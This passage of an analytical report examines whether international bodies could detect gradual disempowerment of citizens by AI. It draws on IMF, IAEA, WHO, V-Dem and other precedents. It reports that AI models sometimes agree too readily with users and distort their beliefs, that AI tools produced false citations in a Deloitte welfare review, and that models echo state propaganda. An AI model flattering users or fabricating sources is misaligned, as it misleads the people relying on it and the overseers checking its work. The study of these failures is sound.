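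The body's leaders would need fixed terms that governments could neither shorten nor renew, since an official who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please those who decide on it. The analysts would need job security too. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank reconsider its use of short-term contracts for the *Doing Business* team, because workers who feared for their jobs had carried out changes they knew were wrong. Terms should also be long, because high turnover at the IMF meant teams were always catching up, and staff working on countries with complex financial systems felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on a first visit.

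A right to publish without approval would matter most at the last step of detection. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office suggested that the IMF consider issuing staff reports on countries without the board's endorsement and having other members review them afterwards. A fixed calendar would also help by preventing anyone from postponing a report until things were calmer.

The right to publish would not have protected *Doing Business*, though, because the pressure came from inside the Bank. The investigators proposed written methods, regular outside audits and tighter limits on who could see the rankings before the report was final. They also suggested giving outside researchers the underlying data. A body that monitored disempowerment should publish its methods before it had results for any country, because it would be hard to tell whether a later change to a definition was meant to improve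 the method or to favour a country.

The founders would also have to make the body's rules hard to change. If an amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, 65 states could block it. That would protect the body from a hostile majority, but not if almost all members were gradually disempowered.

An independent evaluator can help keep staff honest, and the IMF's evaluator has published severe criticism of the organisation that pays for it. But its findings in 2011 repeated those of an earlier review of the IMF's work on Mexico in 1995, which had found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks. Self-censorship is the hardest problem to solve with rules, because staff whose salaries are secure may still want to stay on good terms with the officials they meet every year.

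### Rulers who gain and rulers who lose

If rulers gain influence as their citizens lose it, premise 4 is probably right about what the rulers will want. The record of the IMF and the World Bank suggests that rulers would rarely have to suppress a report themselves. They could question the method, ask for a delay or mention an overdue payment, and the staff might then soften or withhold the report without being told to.

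Rulers who are also losing control have a different interest. In Moravcsik's terms, even a dictator would now want to protect his own ability to overrule the systems that run his state. He might accept a body that only tested whether officials can still stop and reverse an AI system's decisions, whoever those officials serve. Autocracies that would never admit a monitor of democracy might join such a body, and so might democracies that worry about sovereignty.

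But such a body could not detect disempowerment that benefits rulers. If a small elite kept firm control of its AI systems and ignored everyone else, the tests would show that humans were in charge, and the body would clear the governments that had taken the most influence from their citizens.

A ruler who is losing control may also want the results kept private. The IMF has long tried to be both a confidential adviser to governments and a public critic. Before the 2008 crisis, it sometimes delivered its most sensitive warnings orally and in private, and some officials who heard them later admitted they could not remember what the IMF had said.

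The body could instead show its results to the government first and publish them after, say, six months. The government would have time to regain control of its systems before its rivals learned of the problem, and its citizens would still find out. Publication would have to be automatic, because a government that had not fixed the problem by then would have a strong reason to ask for more time.

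## Whether a body can find what a member does not report

Even with secure funding and full freedom to publish, a monitoring body would have little to publish if its members were its only source of information. Premise 3 assumes that bodies depend on their members for data, but international bodies have sometimes found out what a member had hidden or falsified.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared to it. Iraq declared some material and let inspectors check it, but hid a weapons programme from them, part of it at Tuwaitha, the same research centre where they checked the declared material. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, no hard information was available.

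After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the ceasefire terms forced it to admit inspectors to undeclared sites, and other governments gave the inspectors edited versions of their intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until mid-October 1991, during the seventh inspection. It disclosed much more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen its weapons programmes, left the country.

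A monitoring body cannot count on a lost war or a well-placed defector to reveal what a state has hidden, so the IAEA looked for powers it could use in ordinary times. According to PNNL, an American government laboratory, events in Iraq and North Korea showed that the agency was not equipped to detect undeclared activities. The reform that followed produced the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access. Where the Protocol is in force, the IAEA can draw conclusions about undeclared as well as declared material. By the end of 2020, it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities in 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

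The Protocol is the best precedent for a body that looks for things its members have not reported. But Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that states join it voluntarily, and they can also stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021 after five years. Governments also agreed to the Protocol only after the shock of learning that a country under inspection had been working on a bomb, and gradual disempowerment may never produce such a shock.

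### Outbreaks and prices

In 2005, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the rules on disease outbreaks and gave it the right to use unofficial reports. Its sources may include media stories, informal information and reports from other countries (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2023). WHO must then ask the country concerned to verify the information.

COVID-19 tested this arrangement. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff picked up public reports of a pneumonia cluster in the Chinese city of Wuhan, and they asked China for information the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Unofficial sources alerted WHO quickly but were less useful for learning how the disease spread. China did not publicly confirm that people were infecting one another until 20 January, and WHO could not send investigators without China's consent.

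Police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Davies (2017) had already pointed out in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response* that WHO struggled to protect its right to receive reports from people outside government. That right does little to help WHO find outbreaks if the police can punish people for sending reports.

Argentina's government itself published misleading inflation figures. Economists, politicians and the IMF had disputed the data since 2007, according to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013). Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment* (2013) reported that the government fined statisticians who released figures that contradicted its own. But shops display their prices, so private economists could collect them and calculate inflation themselves.

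The IMF found in July 2011 that Argentina had broken its duty to supply accurate data on prices and national output. On 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina, the first member it had ever censured, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. The censure could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights. In *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), the IMF praised the authorities for improving the figures, and it lifted the censure.

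The IMF took about six years to censure Argentina over inflation figures that any shopper could have doubted. It lifted the censure eleven months after a new president took office. Voters may have done as much as the IMF to correct the figures, and they would have less power to do so in a disempowered state.

### When there is no secret

In all three cases, somebody knew the fact or could easily check it. Iraqi scientists knew what they were building, doctors in Wuhan saw their patients, and Argentine shoppers saw the prices. Some of the evidence was also physical, such as the particles left by uranium enrichment, which inspectors can wipe up with a cloth. The monitor's problem was getting information from the people and places that had it.

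A state undergoing gradual disempowerment may have nothing to conceal. In the fictional state of Maravia, officials would now catch only a quarter of errors planted to test them, but the ministry would learn this only if somebody ran such a test. Without that test, its report to an international body would be honest but omit the most important fact. No defector could reveal that fact, and inspectors with full access to the files would not find it.

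Some people in a member state would still know part of what it does not report. A caseworker may know that she approves everything the system recommends, and an engineer may know that nobody has tried the manual procedure for years. Each could easily assume the problem is local. Doctors report an unusual pneumonia because they are trained to recognize an outbreak, but caseworkers are not trained to recognize disempowerment. A monitoring body could publish a short list of signs and invite reports, which would cost little. It would also have to protect the people who sent them, which WHO has found hard.

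An AI system can also leave traces by recording which recommendations officials accepted, how long they took and what they changed. Inspectors with the kind of access that the Additional Protocol gives nuclear inspectors could read these records, then plant faulty decisions to see whether anyone objected.

This requires more of a government than the Protocol does, because the inspectors would be creating evidence as well as looking for it. They would have to run the test inside the state's own offices, on systems that pay real people. Premise 3 is therefore too strong for facts that a state hides, since monitors have found ways around such governments. It is much more plausible for facts that nobody has collected, because the state has to let somebody in to collect them.

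### Experts who rate democracies

Several sources other than governments provide information about politics. One of the largest is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It covers 202 countries and territories and draws on more than 4,200 experts, according to its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how far the government censors the media, rather than how democratic a country is overall. Five or more experts usually answer each question separately, and most are citizens or residents of the country they rate. A statistical model then combines the answers. It adjusts for some experts being harsher than others, gives less weight to those whose ratings diverge from their colleagues', and reports a wider margin of uncertainty when experts disagree.

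No government has to approve V-Dem's results. In 2026 V-Dem lowered the United States' score on its index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.75 to 0.57 (likely range 0.51 to 0.62). That was the largest one-year drop for the United States in a record going back to 1789. IMF staff had hesitated for years to criticise the United States, so an international body that used V-Dem's data would at least have a blunt assessment to cite.

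Researchers disagree about whether such scores reflect conditions in the countries or the mood of the experts. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that experts who keep reading about the decline of democracy may give countries lower scores even when little has changed. They therefore collected indicators that depend less on judgement, and found little sign of a global decline over the past decade.

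Ruling parties had been losing office at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, because governments jailed more journalists while killings fell. Little and Meng accept that some countries, such as Hungary, have backslid. They agree that leaders everywhere might be weakening democracy in ways only experts can see, but they want stronger evidence before believing it.

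In a reply titled *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues object that most of these indicators set a low bar. A leader can intimidate judges and newspapers while still holding multiparty elections, and a clever one avoids breaking rules that are easy to check.

They also argue that general pessimism among experts would have lowered scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Fewer than 1.4% of experts revised their earlier scores, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

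But Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. This would be a correlated failure, in which several observers make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that each expert's rating is typically off by 0.10 in a random direction. The average of five ratings is then typically off by only about 0.045 (0.10 divided by the square root of 5). If the same news stories also lead all five experts to mark the country down by 0.10, the average will be 0.10 too low, and it would still be 0.10 too low with fifty experts.

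Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, looked for such a bias among 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. They asked a random half of the experts about the world first and then about their own country. If pessimism about the world affected judgements of their own country, this order should have lowered those ratings. The average rating of the trend in the expert's own country was 0.31 in that group and 0.35 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

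The same change in question order did make experts gloomier about local restaurants, whose ratings for recent improvement fell from 0.71 to 0.63. So pessimism about the world can spread to other subjects, but the experiment did not detect it spreading to the subject the experts know best. This is only partly reassuring, because swapping two questions is a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part.

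Both ways of measuring democracy have a weakness in detecting gradual disempowerment. Little and Meng's indicators could look healthy in Maravia for decades, because parties could go on losing elections to one another even if none of them could change the pension system. V-Dem's experts could in principle notice the problem, but V-Dem's website describes the electoral principle as making rulers responsive through periodic elections, and in Maravia elections no longer do this.

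V-Dem could add questions about whether ministers can still overrule AI systems. Its experts would then have to judge what happens inside offices that most of them have never seen, and might fall back on their general opinion of AI. The method in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* could help, because it predicts expert ratings using only easily observed features of a democracy. If experts rated a country much lower than predicted, they either shared a bias or had noticed something that the observable features don't show. A monitoring body could use such gaps to decide which countries to examine more closely.

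### What AI companies can see

AI companies hold records that no government or university has. For *Who's in Charge?*, two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and two from outside the company used 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

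To protect users' privacy, a version of Claude did the rating. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, typically because Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already believed. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer.

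Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

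In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A monitor that relies on user satisfaction could therefore miss them, since people may like an interaction that weakens their own judgement.

None of this measures political influence. A man who has Claude write every message to his girlfriend can still vote and strike, and his government may still need his taxes. A woman who has never used a chatbot can lose her influence because AI now does the work she and her neighbours did. *Who's in Charge?* makes this distinction itself, counting people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even when the world does not match those values.

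The study does not class drivers as disempowered when they rely on satellite navigation and cannot steer by the stars. That is reasonable for drivers, but a similar loss of skill in a pensions ministry could leave voters unable to change the rules, even if every official saw the situation clearly and had sound values.

The individual and political kinds of disempowerment could still be connected. The researchers think people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. If AI distorted the values those teams expressed, but the teams still won because they were more efficient, important work could drift away from human values even at that stage. The researchers cite signs that British members of parliament use AI to help write speeches. A similar study of government accounts could examine whether officials ask AI how to carry out a policy or which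 policy to choose, and whether they are asking the second question more often.

A monitoring body might obtain data from an AI company without the state's consent, which would give it a source independent of the state. But the body would need the company's consent, and a company that sells AI to a ministry has a reason not to embarrass that ministry. If the owners of AI companies were gaining influence, the body would also be asking them for evidence of their own gains. And if a government ran a model on its own computers, the company might have no records to share.

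### What citizens can report

A monitoring body could also ask citizens directly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly seven in ten Americans were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working. Pollsters in an open society can collect such figures without official help, but in many autocracies they need a permit, and people may be afraid to answer honestly.

Satisfaction is high in Maravia too, so a monitor would do better to ask people whether they feel they have a say in what the government does, as pollsters have long done. But voters can feel they have a say when they don't, because they cannot see whether a minister can change an AI system.

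People know about their own dealings with the state, and an international body could survey them without any access to the ministry. The survey could ask those who had appealed against a benefits decision whether they had reached a person with the power to change it. If 5% of 2,000 respondents had made such an appeal, the survey would have 100 answers and a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It could not reliably detect a small change in the share who had reached such a person, but it would easily show a fall from 80% to 20%.

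Petitions to courts can uncover more detail than a survey. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, can ask a state for documents and publish a judgment that names it. But the person complaining must be a victim of a specific violation and normally must have tried the national courts first. A woman whom an AI system has wrongly refused a disability payment can meet both conditions, but a voter whose vote has gradually lost its influence cannot point to any decision that harmed her.

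Petitions would therefore reveal faulty AI systems more readily than they would reveal powerless voters. If Maravia's system paid almost everyone correctly, hardly anyone would complain, and the court would have no occasion to ask whether officials could still run it. A badly run system would produce many more cases, and some might force a government to explain who was supervising the software.

### Who pays for the independent sources

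These sources don't depend on the state they assess, but many depend on a few other funders. V-Dem cut its budget from 25 million Swedish kronor in 2024 to about 15 million for 2025 as grants ended and its main sponsor, Sweden's research council, reduced its funding. NAISS's *V-Dem*, from the Swedish organisation that provides V-Dem's computing power, reported that data collection could continue with seven or eight full-time staff. The cuts mainly threatened research on methods, which can reveal whether experts share a bias. In November 2025 the council funded two new V-Dem projects, but these study why democracies recover and when voters stop punishing violations of democratic principles.

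American cuts have done far more damage. In 2025 the United States ended 97% of the democracy, human rights and governance work of its foreign aid agency, USAID, according to Kraus's *US aid cuts are damaging democracy*, published by the campaign group ONE. Together with cuts at the State Department, this removed more than $14 billion and affected work in over 120 countries. *How the US government let support for democracy unravel* (Miolene, 2025) reported that the government had cancelled every programme in its global election-monitoring system.

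Nearly half of the organisations surveyed for the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) had relied on the United States for at least half of their budgets. After the US cut its aid, many laid off staff or suspended programmes, and some closed. Freedom House, whose ratings of political rights and civil liberties are among the best known, said the disruption had severely affected it too. Dai expected non-governmental organisations like these to detect what states would not. Many of them could work without the consent of the government they were watching, but the US decision weakened them in dozens of countries at once.

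Official statistics have become less secure as well. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it lacked the resources, and President Trump dismissed its head after a weak jobs report. Neither event shows that the figures are false. Independent researchers also rely on official statistics. Pollsters usually adjust their samples to match a census, and economists use official wage data to estimate how much income people still earn from work.

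These cuts provide only limited support for premise 5, the claim that less responsive states lose the capacity to detect disempowerment. They did reduce the capacity to observe politics, but they resulted from ordinary budget and political decisions, not from AI or a government's declining need for its citizens. Some of the damage would also be cheap to repair. V-Dem's entire 2025 budget was roughly $1.5 million, which a foundation or a few small states could provide. Those funders could not buy access to a ministry to test its AI systems, because only the government concerned can grant it.

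## When the analysis is produced by AI

A government can lose the capacity to detect disempowerment even if its budgets aren't cut. According to premise 5, this happens partly because AI produces the analysis the government would use to look for the problem. The same could happen in a monitoring body whose staff use AI to read documents, summarise them and draft conclusions.

### How much official analysis AI produces

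Official documents from 2025 and 2026 show individual cases of AI doing this work, but they are a weak basis for judging how common it is. Deloitte (2025) described one case in a letter to Australia's finance department. The country's employment ministry had hired the consulting firm to review a welfare system and agreed that the firm could analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. The ministry licensed the tool and ran it on its own cloud account. Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI system to shorten a summary and complete footnotes.

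*AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (Mirković, 2025) describes a database, developed by the UN Human Rights Office, in which governments record what they have done about UN recommendations. The database now has AI features that turn those records into a suggested report. AI can therefore already help a government write the account of itself that a monitoring body will read.

The two main international reports on AI name many of the people and organisations that worked on them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it prepared its July 2026 report in three months, with a three-day plenary meeting, more than 60 virtual meetings and three people from the United Nations University to help with editing and drafting. It doesn't mention AI tools in that account, so readers cannot tell whether anyone used them. Bengio and colleagues list the outside organisations that reviewed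 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. This list helps readers look for conflicts of interest, but they cannot learn from it whether a model summarised any of the studies.

Using AI for some of the reading would have been reasonable. The Panel cites evidence that AI may have cut the work of screening research papers by roughly 60% in some settings. But anyone weighing a finding about reliance on AI would want to know which models were used for which tasks, and who checked their output.

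### False footnotes in a welfare review

Deloitte's Australian review covered the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise welfare recipients who miss obligations such as appointments. The firm had to check the software against the law and official policy. It used an AI system to shorten texts, including a summary of a lawsuit over an earlier automated system that had wrongly raised debts against welfare recipients.

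The final report was dated 4 July 2025. A welfare academic noticed errors and contacted a journalist, according to correspondence from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. On 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic sources that looked wrong, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The department's *Documents Released Under FOI* shows that five days later the newspaper also questioned the report's citations of court cases. Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had produced false citations, and found more errors when it rechecked the report.

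In September Deloitte told the finance department that its staff had reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. In its October apology to the employment ministry, the firm conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

Deloitte disclosed its use of AI only in the methodology section of the corrected report, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Christopher Rudge, an Australian academic who had criticised the report, objected that the firm had used AI for a core analytical task. The errors Deloitte described in its letter were in the citations, which outsiders can check by looking for the cited work. If AI had misdescribed what the welfare software does, a reader without access to the code could not have known.

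The case shows that the capacity problem in premise 5 can affect a ministry that still answers to voters. However, one case is not enough to estimate how often such cases occur, and consultants made mistakes in footnotes long before AI.

### Mistakes that different models share

A monitoring body might have a second AI model check the first, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the same mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

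In the ranking with 71 models, every question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time on average. In the larger ranking, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

An international body that buys models from different companies may still find that they make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

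In the ranking with 71 models, accuracy had more effect than supplier on whether two models made the same errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

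The researchers also had some models grade the answers of others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would also have given. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can attract people as well as models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test closer to a monitor's work. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

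But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer in at most 1.6% of cases. A monitoring body could run several models and give the points they disagree on to a lawyer, instead of accepting the majority answer. This should work best for questions with a settled answer, such as what a statute requires. Whether ministers still control pension policy is a harder question, and nobody has an answer key to test the models on first.

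### Slant towards governments that control the press

Shared mistakes do more damage when they all favour the government being examined. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether governments that control their media also influence AI output about them. Five of its six studies concern China.

In a public collection of Chinese-language web text that developers use to train models, about 3.1 million documents (1.64%) contained passages that matched articles the state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of this material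 in.

Commercial models also seem to have been trained on state media. When the researchers gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from these outlets, the models completed between 3% and 10% correctly.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 64,000 articles, it called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

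The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, with both answers unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. When the questions were not about China, they chose each answer about half the time.

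The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the English answers are a baseline that isn't necessarily accurate. The judges were also AI models, each rating models from its own company, which is a weakness given what Kim and colleagues found. In the Chinese case, though, the AI judge's result was close to that of the human judges for the same model. It preferred the Chinese answer 72.6% of the time.

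A secretariat that relied on a model to describe politics in member states could therefore get the most flattering answers about those with the least free press. The risk may be smaller when staff supply the documents and ask only for a summary, because the model can then rely less on what it learned in training. But the documents can also be slanted.

This can all happen without a government intending it. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it publishes a lot, uses consistent wording and writes in a language that few other countries use. Suppose the fictional state of Maravia had its own language, and most writing in that language about the benefits system came from ministry press releases. A model might repeat the ministry's praise because its training data contained little else. These experiments did not test whether models also play down reliance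 on AI.

This is the evidence on AI-written analysis that best links weak analysis to unresponsive government, as premise 5 requires. Unlike false footnotes, which can appear anywhere, this slant grows as press freedom shrinks.

### When people stop checking

Human review is the usual safeguard against bad AI output, but people may think less carefully once they have an answer in front of them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves.

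They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

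People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Those with access to it were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those without access), even though it was wrong about half the time.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles it got wrong was 12.1% with the time limit and 20.4% without it. The pattern persisted in a third experiment, in which the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done.

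Puzzles differ greatly from policy analysis, and an expert working in her own field might be less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. People could also choose whether to ask the chatbot, so those who asked may have been the least confident, which would exaggerate how readily people follow it. This does not affect the comparison between 71.0% and 31.5%, because the puzzles the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random.

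Deferring to AI can still be a good policy on average. Based on the first experiment's figures, people with the chatbot would do better than people without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, people with it would get about 69% of puzzles right. Shaw and Nave accept that deference can be sensible when the AI is better than the person.

But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and when the chatbot was wrong, people with it did worse than people without it. Using AI could therefore make a secretariat's reports more accurate overall while making its human reviewers less likely to catch the remaining errors.

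### Whether AI can assess reliance on AI

An assessment written by AI can be accurate. An AI system that reads Maravia's records could correctly report that officials still control the benefits system, or that a ministry can no longer work without AI. But such an assessment does not prove that AI has not distorted the country's analysis. If it had, the system that wrote the assessment might have the same distortion and could still report that officials are in control.

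As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a country has a 20% chance of being in trouble. A team of human analysts misses the problem in 30% of troubled countries and raises a false alarm in 10% of healthy ones. If the team finds nothing wrong, the chance of trouble falls to about 8%. A team that relies on AI has the same false alarm rate but misses 60% of real problems, because its tools tend to miss the same things as the ministry's. If this team finds nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 14%.

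But if the second team raises an alarm, the chance of trouble rises from 20% to 50%. A monitoring body could therefore treat an AI-produced warning as a useful lead but give much less weight to AI-produced reassurance.

A government might use AI to draft its report to a human rights committee, the committee's staff might use AI to summarise the report, and diplomats might use AI to read the summary. Each could assume that somebody else had looked at the original records.

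The most direct remedy is for people to repeat part of the analysis without seeing what the AI produced. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that they have to do this before reading the AI's answer, because reading it may weaken their judgement. They also have to sample documents that the AI set aside. Suppose the AI reads 50,000 documents and marks 500 as important. Reviewers will naturally check the 500, but any important documents the AI missed are among the other 49,500. If they read 300 of those at random and find one important document, the best estimate is that the AI missed about 165. The real number could be anywhere from about four to about 900, so the body would need a larger sample for a precise estimate.

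Comparing models from different countries can help analysts account for political slant. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin influences its political judgements. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which is a more direct route for state influence than training data. If a Chinese and an American model both criticised the same Chinese ministry, that would be stronger evidence than the same criticism from two American models. Shared approval of the ministry would be weaker evidence, because Chinese state media also seem to have influenced American companies' models.

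Publishing the inputs would let outsiders help check the analysis. An academic could find the false footnotes in Deloitte's work because they were public. Anyone can also look up the 386 references listed in the UN panel's July report. A monitoring body that used AI could also publish the documents and instructions it gave the model, the model's version and the unedited output. Mirković warns that human rights findings based on AI risk being dismissed if nobody can explain how the system reached them. A government accused of losing control to AI would be quick to make that objection.

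All of this requires people who can still do the analysis themselves. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who repeatedly rely on AI to help examine patients can become worse at working without it. A secretariat might have to give its analysts regular work without AI, though this is slower, so that they can still carry out the checks.

### Reading what nobody reads now

Without AI, monitors would not read most official documents at all, so using AI often doesn't replace careful human analysis. Suppose each of the UN's 193 members publishes 2,000 relevant laws, budget papers and court rulings a year, and each document takes half an hour to read. Reading them all would take 193,000 hours, the work of about 110 full-time staff, but the UN panel's secretariat has only 21 people.

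Human analysts also share blind spots, as IMF economists did before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI system trained on their publications might have repeated their mistakes, but one that listed every bank larger than its country's economy would have drawn attention to Iceland.

Human rights monitors already use AI. Mirković reports that AI systems have used satellite images to identify destroyed villages in Darfur and track attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Danish Refugee Council uses past data to forecast where people will be displaced, and Plan International, a children's rights charity, uses machine learning to sort human rights documents by subject and by the group they affect. AI can also compare a government's report with press coverage and NGO reports and flag contradictions.

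The satellite work is the most impressive because a government cannot edit the image of a burned village, but disempowerment would leave mostly written traces. AI would be most useful where no single document looks alarming. In Maravia, it might find that the office that could pay benefits by hand had shrunk from 400 staff to six over fifteen budgets, that an amendment had removed the right to appeal to a person, and that officials had told several courts they could not explain a decision. A human analyst could find this too, but would first need a reason to look at Maravia's benefits system.

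AI could also help monitors who start late reconstruct part of the baseline. They can no longer test how many planted errors officials used to catch, but the old budgets, laws and rulings are often still in the archives, where a model could read them.

Even an AI that reads well can only find what documents contain, so it cannot determine whether Maravia's officials notice errors if nobody has tested this. Mirković adds that official data can be sparse or politically manipulated, and that models trained on it may under-report violations. Small organisations, particularly in poorer countries, often cannot afford the best tools, so the groups closest to the victims may benefit least.

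Saving labour also conflicts with checking the result. If AI cut those 193,000 hours of reading by the 60% that the Panel mentions, the rest would still need about 44 people. To cover every member with a staff of 21, a body would have to let AI discard most documents without anyone seeing them, so the AI's mistakes there would be the hardest to notice.

### Evidence that would settle it

AI would probably find far more of the relevant documents than human analysts would. Suppose 1,000 documents containing evidence of disempowerment are scattered through the output of all the UN's members. If human analysts read a random 5% of everything and recognised the evidence 90% of the time, they would find 45. AI that read everything but recognised the evidence only 60% of the time would find 600. Real analysts choose what to read, so they would do better than a random sample, but they seem unlikely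 to close the gap.

Which countries the 400 missed documents come from matters as much as how many were missed. If they were spread evenly across countries, the body would still have enough evidence to investigate most countries in trouble. If most came from countries that control their press, the body might give its best reports to the governments that most needed examining, and cite a huge number of documents in support of each report.

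An experiment could show which is more likely. Researchers could plant evidence of problems in a set of documents, then give teams of analysts with and without AI the same documents and the same number of hours to work on them. They would count the problems each team found, the ones it missed and its false alarms. Past scandals would make a poor test because a model's training data may include the outcome. Researchers would need new or invented documents, in several languages and in the style of both free and controlled media.

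The planted problems should include both ordinary ones, such as a corrupt contract, and a ministry that can no longer work without its AI. If the teams with AI found more of both, AI would have increased their capacity, and premise 5 would be wrong about monitoring bodies that use AI this way. If they found more corrupt contracts but fewer ministries that depend on AI, AI would be making monitors better at finding ordinary problems but worse at detecting disempowerment.

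## Whether member states would catch it in one another

If a monitoring body misses gradual disempowerment in one member state, another member may still notice it. Embassies report on the countries that host them, and finance ministries study their competitors. Premise 6 is that this won't help, because member states fail together. The obvious reply is that AI will spread unevenly, so governments that it has changed less could see what is happening elsewhere. Rivals could too, and they would have a motive to look.

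### How many members have to miss it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fictional state of Maravia belongs to a body with 20 other members. Each of them independently has a 20% chance of noticing that Maravia's voters have lost their influence. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%.

But the members might share a blind spot. If there is a 30% chance that a single cause blinds all of them, the chance that they all miss it rises from 1% to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.01), or about 31%. Adding members barely helps, because even 192 of them would all miss it 30% of the time.

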